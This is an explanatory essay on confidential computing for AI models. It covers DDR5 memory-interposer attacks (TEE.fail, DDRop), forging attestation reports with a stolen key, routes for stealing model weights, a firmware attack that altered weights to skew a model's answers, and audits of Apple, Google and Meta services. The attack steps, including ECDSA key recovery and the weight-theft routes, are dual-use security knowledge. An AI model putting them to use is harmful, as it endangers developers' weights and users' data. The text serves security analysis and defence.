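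All three attacks had limits that looked reassuring. Intel (2025) stated that WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. Keysight wrote on 22 October 2025 that the two attacks didn't directly apply to DDR5 or TDX. This was correct, but it stopped being reassuring six days later.

### TEE.fail

On 28 October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reported the first such attack on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of tapping a memory bus at about $170,000. The researchers tapped one for under $1,000 with a home-made interposer, tweezers, a soldering iron and an outdated, second-hand logic analyser, which records electrical signals.

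The equipment could monitor only one memory channel, and Intel requires at least eight modules, or 16 channels, to run TDX. So the researchers worked out which addresses belonged to the module they could monitor, and had the host's operating system place the target's memory there. They also had to keep pushing data out of the processor's cache, because data that stays in the cache never crosses the bus. The attacker therefore needs control of the host software as well as physical access.

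Their target on Intel's machines was the Provisioning Certification Enclave, a small Intel program that certifies the keys used to sign attestation reports. It signs with ECDSA, which uses a new secret number *k* for each signature. To save time, the program splits *k* into short pieces and uses each piece to look up a precalculated value in a table.

If the pieces are five bits long, the table has only 32 entries. The researchers built a dictionary of the ciphertexts these entries produce and matched it against what crossed the bus, which gave them *k* piece by piece. The rest is textbook arithmetic. An ECDSA signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, that satisfy

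*s = (z + r·d) / k*  (modulo a known prime),

where *z* is a hash of the signed message and *d* is the private key. Anyone who knows *k* can solve this for *d*:

*d = (s·k − z) / r*.

The researchers needed only one signature to extract the key. With it, they could approve their own attestation keys and sign any TDX report they liked, on any computer. The machine they took the key from was fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status, UpToDate. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* adds that one of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at that level. Accounts of how long the attack takes range from three minutes to about 15.

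Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, but AMD's signing key stays with the security processor, so TEE.fail didn't obtain it. TEE.fail did extract signing keys from OpenSSL inside a CVM on Zen 5, AMD's latest generation, with ciphertext hiding on. OpenSSL's code was written to take the same time and follow the same steps for any key, which normally prevents side channels but doesn't help when the values themselves are recognisable on the bus.

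### Why a forged processor report also defeats the GPU's

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, Phala's toolkit for running containers in TDX, and two applications built on it, one of them a front end for a language model. They ran the applications' workloads with no TEE and presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Both applications passed the check, although the attack didn't break NVIDIA's cryptography.

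The reason is that nobody outside can see which CVM a GPU belongs to. In the earlier example, a developer's key server releases the key to encrypted weights after checking a report from the processor and one from the GPU. With a stolen Intel key, an attacker could satisfy it as follows:

1. An ordinary computer asks for the weights' key, and the server replies with a nonce.
2. The attacker passes the nonce to a genuine GPU in confidential mode somewhere else, such as a rented one, and gets back a valid report.
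3. The attacker writes a processor report that lists the measurements the developer expects and includes a hash of the GPU's report and the attacker's own public key. The stolen key signs it.
4. The server finds nothing wrong and encrypts the weights' key for the attacker.

The GPU's session keys would normally prevent this, because approved software in the CVM sends the weights only to the GPU it has checked, but here no approved software is running. The GPU's report proves that a good GPU exists, but only the processor's report can prove that the right program is using it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) states that the GPU's confidential mode can't operate without a CVM.

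NVIDIA could tie each GPU report to a particular confidential virtual machine. That would stop an attacker from using someone else's report, but probably not from using a GPU the attacker rents, since the attacker could forge a matching processor report.

### DDRop and the missing guarantee of freshness

TEE.fail could only read traffic on the memory bus, which it had to slow down so that old equipment could keep up. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) uses an interposer that changes what the memory contains. The interposer costs under $200 to build, runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install.

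DDRop causes an error that makes the memory module ignore a write, and it stops the error message from reaching the processor. The old value stays in memory and still decrypts correctly. The processor can't detect this because server memory encryption doesn't guarantee freshness, meaning that data is the latest version. CacheWarp similarly undid writes from software, and AMD could patch it. A patch can do much less against DDRop, which works on the wires outside the chip.

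The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes how researchers used DDRop on Intel TDX to drop the writes that clear a new page table. The table kept data they had planted there, which let their own virtual machine reach any physical address. They read a victim's private memory, switched a victim into debug mode, and overwrote the launch measurement so that a machine they controlled could pass attestation as a trusted one. They showed the memory read and the switch to debug mode only in TDX's default mode, without the optional memory checksum. DDRop also interferes with confidential virtual machines on AMD's chips.

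| Interposer | Memory | Cost | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Reads ciphertext, recovers an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | $50 | Redirects addresses, replays old ciphertext |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Reads ciphertext, recovers a key that can forge TDX reports |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Under $200 | Drops writes, forges a TDX launch measurement |

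When TEE.fail became public, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. This is only mildly comforting, because a successful attack of this kind would leave little for a customer to find. The DDRop team is also publishing its board designs and code, which makes the work even cheaper to copy.

### For whom are physical attacks out of scope?

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD responded to TEE.fail by saying it plans no mitigations, because it doesn't promise that SEV-SNP will stop physical attacks. Intel likewise said the research didn't change its position. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

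Intel and AMD had published this limit years earlier, so they didn't break a promise. But customers often buy confidential computing because they have heard that even the cloud provider can't see their data, and the provider owns the building, so it has physical access to the machines.

The limit is acceptable for a hospital that rents from a large cloud provider and worries about neighbours, intruders or a rogue administrator who works remotely, because none of them can insert an interposer. The attack would be hard even for an insider, because TEE.fail and DDRop require access to both the host software and the physical server, and a large provider can give these to different people. The interposer also has to be in place before the hospital's CVM starts, since nobody can swap a memory module in a running server.

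However, the hospital is safe only if it checks where its CVM is running. A rogue administrator with no access to the server room could buy a second-hand Intel server, extract its key at home, and use the key to forge a report that makes an ordinary virtual machine in the cloud look confidential. Calling physical attacks out of scope hides this problem, because guarding the provider's building doesn't protect its tenants from keys stolen elsewhere.

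For other customers, the operator's physical access is the whole reason for using a TEE. Some blockchain networks let anyone run a server and rely on attestation to keep strangers honest. Chuang and colleagues attacked two of them:

- BuilderNet assembles blocks for Ethereum and handles millions of dollars a month. A malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. The essay on permissionless TEEs notes that the demonstration used a non-production instance.
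- Secret, a network for private contracts with a market value of $57 million, stores one master key in a TEE on every validating server. Taking it from a single machine exposed the whole network's data.

A developer who sends encrypted weights to a customer's own server room is in the same position, because the customer can open the server at any time. So is anyone who fears that a government will order the cloud provider to cooperate. Neither the attack's $200 cost nor the need for the owner's consent protects these people, and the vendors' exclusion of such attacks removes most of what they were paying for.

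### Proving where the machine is

Ordinary data-centre security is the main defence on existing hardware. Locked racks, cameras, inspections and a rule that two people must be present make it harder to fit an interposer unnoticed. But a customer can't check any of these remotely, so several schemes try to at least prove who owns the machine.

AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that replaces the chip's own and identifies the provider. Intel now ships the tools for its ownership statements under the name Platform Ownership Endorsements. Data Center Execution Assurance uses a separate security chip or its virtual equivalent on the host, which adds 300 to 550 milliseconds to a check.

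*TEE Anchor*, by an engineer at the confidential computing company Acompany, has the owner of the processors sign a list of their permanent identity numbers. The verifier then checks that the number in each attestation report is on the list. This works even against a stolen Intel key, because Intel's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. A report forged with a key from a processor in someone's home still carries that processor's number, which isn't on the list. The method works with both Intel and AMD processors and adds about 5 milliseconds.

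An owner has to remove processors from the list when it sells them. More fundamentally, proof of ownership protects a customer from outsiders who pretend to be the provider, but not from the provider itself. The customer has to trust the operator again, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. Permissionless networks can restrict themselves to approved data centres, as several have started to do, but then not everyone can take part.

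### Can the memory encryption be redesigned?

The operator can still break the protection. Intel's original SGX for personal computers had both of the properties that later designs lack. It mixed a counter into the encryption of each piece of memory, so the ciphertext changed with every write. It also kept the counters in a tree of checksums whose top was inside the processor, where an attacker couldn't replace it with an old version.

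This protection is harder to provide for larger memories. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave it up when it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. In a simple tree where each checksum covers eight items, 512 megabytes needs 8 levels and a terabyte needs 12. Every read from memory may require checking several levels. If each 64-byte piece had an 8-byte counter, the counters alone would fill 128 gigabytes of that terabyte. Real designs pack counters more tightly, but the extra memory traffic is hard to avoid.

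A lower-overhead design might omit the tree and give the memory module a secure channel to the processor, with a counter that both sides advance. An interposer then couldn't replay an old message or drop one without being detected. This would require new memory modules as well as new processors. Changing the ciphertext with each write would, on its own, stop TEE.fail's dictionary attack but not DDRop, because an attacker who drops a write leaves the old ciphertext and its matching counter in memory.

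None of this helps with current servers, because Intel says it can't change their encryption engine through microcode. Programmers can add random data to sensitive values so that the values encrypt differently each time, but TEE.fail predicts that this would add a lot of overhead. It is practical for a few cryptographic keys, but much less so for everything a language model's serving software writes to memory.

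GPU memory on an H100 or B200 is harder to attack than CPU memory because it has no socket for an interposer. The easiest way to get the weights is therefore through CPU memory, even though they spend little time there.

### Altering a model's answers through the server's firmware

An operator, or an intruder with the operator's powers, may want to change a model's answers rather than steal anything. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes such an attack, which the firmware security company Eclypsium demonstrated with NVIDIA in October 2026. Eclypsium altered a model's weights in memory, which raised the model's estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. In another test, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported that the attack took less than a minute and gave users no sign of it.

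Checking the model's files wouldn't have revealed the change. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's report, which calls this an "integrity gap" between the model that passed verification and the one producing answers. Subtler changes could be worse. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) cites the report's example of a coding model that starts to weaken checks on security certificates in the software it writes.

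*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) explains that the attacker needed a foothold in either the server's management controller or its data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. Some protections also had to be off. Once in the DPU, the attacker could read and change the server's memory. An earlier Eclypsium talk, Lyakhov's *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, showed how to get past secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and attack its host through direct memory access (DMA).

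Two independent hardware experts whom CNN consulted found Eclypsium's results credible. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. Eclypsium sells products that check firmware, so it benefits from attention to the problem, but NVIDIA's reply doesn't contradict its finding. Servers are vulnerable when those protections are off, and customers usually can't see how the provider has set them.

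Confidential mode would very probably have stopped the demonstrated attack. The barriers described earlier would keep the DPU out of the CVM's private memory and the management controller out of the GPU's protected memory. Any change to the weights on their way to the GPU would make the transfer fail. This conclusion comes from the design, because the demonstration ran with protections off.

It also assumes that the operator has no working attack on the CVM itself. *Mior*, for example, needs only host software and lets the hypervisor write to a CVM's memory, so an attacker could change the weights there before the encrypted link carries them to the GPU. A developer can reduce this risk by having the CVM's measured software check a hash of the weights just before loading them, but an attacker who can write to the CVM's memory at any time could alter that software too.

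## Whose secrets does it protect in practice, the user's or the developer's?

The same confidential computing hardware can protect the user's secrets, the developer's, or both at once. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) hides its contents from everyone outside it, so whose secrets it protects depends on who chooses the software inside and who can check that software. A messaging company can use a CVM to hide users' prompts from its own staff. A model developer can use one to hide weights from a cloud provider, or from the customer who runs the model.

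*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, treats protecting the user's secrets and protecting the developer's as independent goals. In the earlier example, a developer released the key to its encrypted weights only to approved software in the hospital's CVM. This protects the developer but not necessarily the hospital, because the approved software also reads the patients' files and, if the developer wrote it, could send them to the developer. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious software image from the model provider among the threats that confidential computing doesn't stop.

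The user's and the developer's secrets are both safe only if both parties can read the source code and rebuild the program to check its hash, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend.

### Three services that hide data from their own operator

Apple, Google and Meta each run a service that processes phone users' private data on servers and aims to keep that data from the company itself. The services discard the data after use, give administrators no way to log in, and make it hard to single out one person's requests. They differ mainly in how much an outsider can check.

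Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, describes AMD confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA H100s that summarise messages and suggest replies. The WhatsApp app contains AMD's root key and checks the processor's report itself. It also requires proof that Cloudflare, an outside company, has recorded the software's hash in a log. Meta therefore shouldn't be able to run a special version for one user without leaving a trace. Researchers Meta considers eligible can inspect the programs. The models and system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) stay private, although the log records their hashes.

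Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, instead of NVIDIA GPUs, and uses AMD CVMs for the surrounding work. The phone relies on Google's internal checks to decide whether a server is genuine. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that the phone trusts a fixed public key, and that a central Google system called Borg Prime checks each server before the server can use the matching private key. Google publishes hashes of its server programs but not the programs themselves, so outsiders can notice that a program has changed but can't tell from the hash what it does. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later.

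Apple's Private Cloud Compute started in 2024 on Apple's own chips. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in 2026 that some of the work would move to Google Cloud, on NVIDIA GPUs, Intel TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's devices will accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple has promised to publish every program and to give researchers access to live machines. Google Cloud describes open-source host software that outsiders can inspect.

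Apple supplements confidential computing by verifying the host's software and firmware and keeping a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the service. Attestation for any component that could leak user data must rely on at least two independent vendors. A stolen Intel key, which is enough to forge a TDX report, should therefore not be enough to add a fake machine. Someone who tampers with a machine already on the ledger is harder to exclude. Apple planned to phase in these protections over the summer of 2026, so its announcement described the intended system rather than the one running on the first day.

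### What outside auditors found

The audits found fewer problems with the hardware than with what the services forgot to check. The security company Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks on Meta's system and reported 28 issues in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), eight of them of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several:

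- The CVM loaded settings after the hardware had measured its software. A malicious Meta employee could have used one setting to load extra code that copied every message, and the attestation report would still have looked correct. The escape from NVIDIA's container toolkit used the same kind of setting.
- The measurement left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have invented a device with permission to read the CVM's memory.
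- The app believed the firmware version in the attestation report, which compromised firmware could falsify. It now checks the version in a certificate that AMD signs.
- The report contained no fresh value from the user's device. An attacker who broke into one CVM once could have reused its report and keys indefinitely.

Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly before launch, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. For the last problem in the list, it added a nonce. This stops simple reuse, but other researchers later found that an attacker with a stolen private key could still carry out relay attacks.

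The security company NCC Group spent 115 person-days on a second audit of Meta's system. According to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*, the audit found a strong privacy design with some critical dependencies and remaining openings for attack.

Anderson and colleagues, also at NCC Group, spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's service, including 15 on the public summary. Their review excluded the AMD-based computing platform and the phone apps. Their most notable technical finding was a timing leak in the relay that hides users' internet addresses. The leak could identify a user under certain conditions, but they rated it hard to exploit.

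Their more important conclusion is that Google's design gives strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose user data, for example by having Borg Prime approve an altered server. Google, however, says the data is unavailable to anyone but the user, "including Google". Anderson and colleagues consider this limit unavoidable, because whoever designs the chip could always build in a leak. But the company that runs the service doesn't have to be the one that designs the chip. Google does both, so its users have to trust it in both roles. Meta's users have to trust that Meta and its hardware suppliers won't collude, a case that Meta leaves outside its threat model.

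Less outside evidence has been published about Apple. Apple (2026) released a report with the accounting firm Ernst & Young on its controls over the system that sets up the servers. The report covers the year to April 2026, so it predates the summer preview on Google Cloud. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27*, a company blog post, describes a flaw that let an attacker write files with full privileges while one of Apple's servers started up. Apple has fixed it. The post argues that attestation missed part of the start-up process, which would be the same kind of mistake Trail of Bits found at Meta.

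| | Apple, on Google Cloud | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs, Titan | AMD SEV-SNP, Google TPUs, Titan | AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA H100 |
| Who checks the server for the user | The user's device | Google's internal systems | The user's app, using Cloudflare's log |
| What outsiders can inspect | All programs, according to Apple's promise | Hashes; hired auditors also saw source code | Programs, if Meta considers the researcher eligible |
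| Published outside review | Set-up controls, before the move to Google Cloud | NCC Group | Trail of Bits and NCC Group |

### Data that leaves the protected area on purpose

A service can also reveal data through its normal features. If a WhatsApp user asks about recent news, Meta's model may write a web search query, which leaves the CVM as plain text and goes through Meta's servers to a search company. Meta allows up to five 100-character queries per prompt, so up to 500 characters based on a private conversation can leave the CVM. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the queries, but their wording may reveal it. Users can see the queries and turn web search off.

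Logs are a less visible risk. Engineers can't log in to the system, so they need some information from it to make repairs. Meta's CVMs export only log messages that match an approved list, and the list is part of the measured software. Google blocks all outgoing data by default and makes exceptions by type. In both systems, users depend on engineers to judge correctly which messages are harmless.

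Similar services exist for companies. Cohere's *Security Model* describes one meant to prevent the cloud provider, the model's supplier and Cohere itself from reading a customer's prompts.

### Which attackers should a developer plan for?

The developer, by contrast, worries that someone will copy the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for which the research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts, explains that weights deserve special protection because they combine the results of expensive computing, data and research in one set of files. A thief needs only the model's structure and some computing power to use them without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

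The RAND report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says SL1 protects against amateurs, SL3 against cybercrime groups and insiders, and SL5 against states that have made the developer a priority target. SL4 protects against attackers such as state-sponsored groups. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* adds that the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack. Irregular was formerly called Pattern Labs, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

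For SL4 and SL5, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing when it is available. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the conditions:

- The hardware resists physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights is created inside the TEE and stays there.
- The developer fixes the code in advance, has it audited and signs it. The audit has to confirm that the code uses the weights only for the AI workload and can't leak them.

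Current servers fail the first condition, as TEE.fail and DDRop showed. A developer can meet the other two conditions and add guards and locked racks, but confidential computing on today's processors still doesn't meet SL5 or, on a strict reading, even SL4. According to SecurityWeek, RAND said in 2024 that protecting internet-connected models from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible" and warned that the necessary measures could take five years.

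### How a developer can serve a model without exposing it

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design keeps the weights encrypted whenever they are outside the CVM. As in the earlier example, a key server releases the key, this time to a small loader program that runs the model. The loader contains no secrets of its own, so anyone can inspect it, and the developer can reuse it for different models.

The operator's staff have no login to the CVM. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend restricting access to the control system too, because someone who can't read a server's memory may still be able to copy the server or change its security rules. The CVM communicates through one fixed channel, and the loader may send only what is needed to answer requests.

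AI companies have published more about their plans to protect weights than about working systems that do so. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* says the company is researching and building this technology for both user privacy and weight security. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a 70% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. Google already serves Gemini this way in Private AI Compute, but in its documents it concentrates on users' data and doesn't claim that the weights are safe from its own staff. Microsoft rents out H100s in confidential mode on Azure, which helps its customers, but it is unclear whether Microsoft or OpenAI protects its own most advanced models this way.

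### Five ways to steal the weights

| Route | Effect of confidential computing | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Host administrator | Blocks ordinary access | Hardware and firmware flaws, physical attacks |
| Neighbour on the same server | Blocks most attacks, even after a break-out | The same flaws, if the neighbour gains control of the host |
| Flaw in the serving code | Leaves it open | Limits on outgoing data make theft slower |
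| Insider who can change the approved software | Leaves it open unless several people must agree | Collusion, copies of the weights elsewhere |
| Copying the model through its answers | Leaves it open | Usage limits and monitoring |

The first two routes face the barriers described in earlier sections. A host administrator needs an unpatched flaw or physical access to the server. A neighbour who doesn't share the GPU would first have to break out into the host, and would then face the same barriers.

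A flaw in the serving code is more dangerous because the attacker gets inside the CVM, where the weights are unencrypted. An attacker who can run code there but can send out only text that looks like ordinary answers would need 250 million answers to steal a terabyte of weights, assuming 1,000 tokens, or about 4 kilobytes, per answer. This is a strong reason to restrict the outgoing channel, but the restriction doesn't help if the attacker already has a copy of the encrypted weights, because the decryption key fits in a single answer. The developer therefore has to guard the encrypted weights as well and should erase the key from memory once the weights are loaded.

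Developers can also reduce the damage from such flaws. Meta removed unneeded parts from vLLM, the program it uses to serve models, and runs it in a container without a normal network connection. It loads models in a format that can hold weights but no executable code, so a tampered model file can't run code.

An insider who can add programs to the key server's approved list without a second person's approval can add a version that copies the weights out, and attestation will correctly report that approved software is running. NVIDIA lists a compromised administrator of the key-release system among the threats it doesn't cover.

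How easily an attacker can get the key depends on where the developer keeps it. If a cloud provider's key service holds it, someone who takes over the developer's administrator account can grant themselves access with a simple change to the rules. The developer can run its own key server instead, but then has to secure it and write the code that checks attestation reports. Keeping the key inside the TEE comes closest to RAND's condition, but is harder to build because a CVM may have no safe place to store the key when it shuts down. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key server offline except when a model has to load.

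None of these arrangements helps if one employee can still change the loader. Meta requires several people to review its builds, and its outside log makes a secret change easier to discover. A developer protecting its weights could do both. But an insider may be able to take the weights without going through the server. Training usually produces unencrypted weights, and the speaker in *Security* says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. An unencrypted backup can also expose them. To prevent this, a developer would have to train inside a TEE too, or destroy every unencrypted copy afterwards.

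The last route is to ask the model many questions and train another model on the answers. The hardware can't prevent this, because it releases answers to every authorised user. It may even make such copying harder to notice. The user's privacy directly conflicts with the developer's secrecy here, because a company that can't read its users' prompts can't search them for someone systematically collecting answers. Meta and Google limit usage through anonymous tokens, which slows a single account but makes it harder to connect several accounts to one attacker. A company could run a detector inside the CVM and export only a warning, but even that would reveal something about a private conversation.

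The methods behind a model are even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. A CVM can protect a file of weights, but it can't protect what engineers remember about how the model was made.

### Proving how a model was made

Attestation can also serve third parties. A regulator might want proof that a developer trained a model on a certain dataset, or that the model achieved a reported test score, while the developer wants to keep the data and weights private.

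*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this, built with Intel TDX and an H100. A program in the CVM carries out the task and hashes its inputs and outputs, which for an evaluation are the model, the test questions and the score. The CVM puts these hashes and evidence from the GPU into the processor's signed report. The regulator can check which files produced the score by comparing the hashes with values from a source it trusts.

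Large datasets cause a problem because they don't fit in protected memory. The CVM reads records from an ordinary disk in random order, and the host could change a record after the CVM has checked the file. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the CVM reads it, and combines the results by multiplication:

*H = h(b₁) × h(b₂) × … × h(bₙ)*  (modulo a 2,048-bit prime)

Here *h* turns each record *b* into a large number. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the same records give the same *H* however the training program shuffles them. The CVM includes each record's position number in its hash, which reveals whether the host has swapped one record for another.

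The cost depends on how much computing each hash accompanies:

| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
| 50 prompts to Llama 3.1 8B in chat sessions | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |
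| One prompt to Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |
| Preparing 1% of a book dataset | 236 seconds | 379 seconds | 60% |

The tasks that involve a dataset read it from disk. When the dataset was in protected memory, training took almost no extra time. Chantasantitam and colleagues report less than 11% overhead for common tasks, but they divide the added time by the new, longer total, while the percentages here divide it by the original time. The overhead for a single prompt is so high because the system spends about 27 seconds hashing the model and the other inputs and outputs. A longer chat spreads that time over many answers.

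The experiments show that the method works at a small scale. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and the researchers leave training on several machines to future work. A valid report proves only that a certain operation ran on certain files. It can't show that the developer had the right to use the data, that the test was good, or that the developer didn't run the test 20 times and submit the best result.

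Excluding physical attacks is a more serious weakness. The company that wants to pass the check has a motive to cheat, and if it owns the machine, it also has all the time it needs to attach a device to the memory. With a stolen Intel key, it could sign a report for training that never happened. A regulator would be safer if the developer had to run the task in an independent data centre.

### Is the technology oversold?

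Supporters compare the technology with ordinary servers, where an intruder in the host can read every prompt and copy the weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that one boundary can protect both parties, because a thief who wants the weights has to break the same defences that protect users' messages. This gives a developer a commercial reason to maintain protections that also benefit its users. Trail of Bits found 28 issues, most of them fixable, and still concluded that TEEs can support private AI features if developers pay rigorous attention to detail.

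Critics object that confidential computing often protects least the people with the most reason to want it, because the party they fear may have physical access to the server. Most users can't check an attestation report or read the published programs, so in practice they trust researchers to do it. Anthropic's phrase "cryptographically guaranteed" also leaves out that the result depends on the chip makers' keys, correct firmware and someone's judgement about which software to approve.

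The critics are right about the advertising. Their argument supports designs in which no single company controls everything, rather than a return to ordinary servers, which have all of these weaknesses and more. Apple's move to Google Cloud is a step towards such designs, because Apple controls the software while Google owns the data centre.

This separation would matter if a government demanded a user's messages. A company that can't read them has nothing to hand over, but a court could order it to change its software. Under Apple's and Meta's rules, the changed software would have to appear in a public record before users' devices accepted it, and a researcher could examine it. Google could currently comply by approving the change internally, and an outsider would see at most a new hash.
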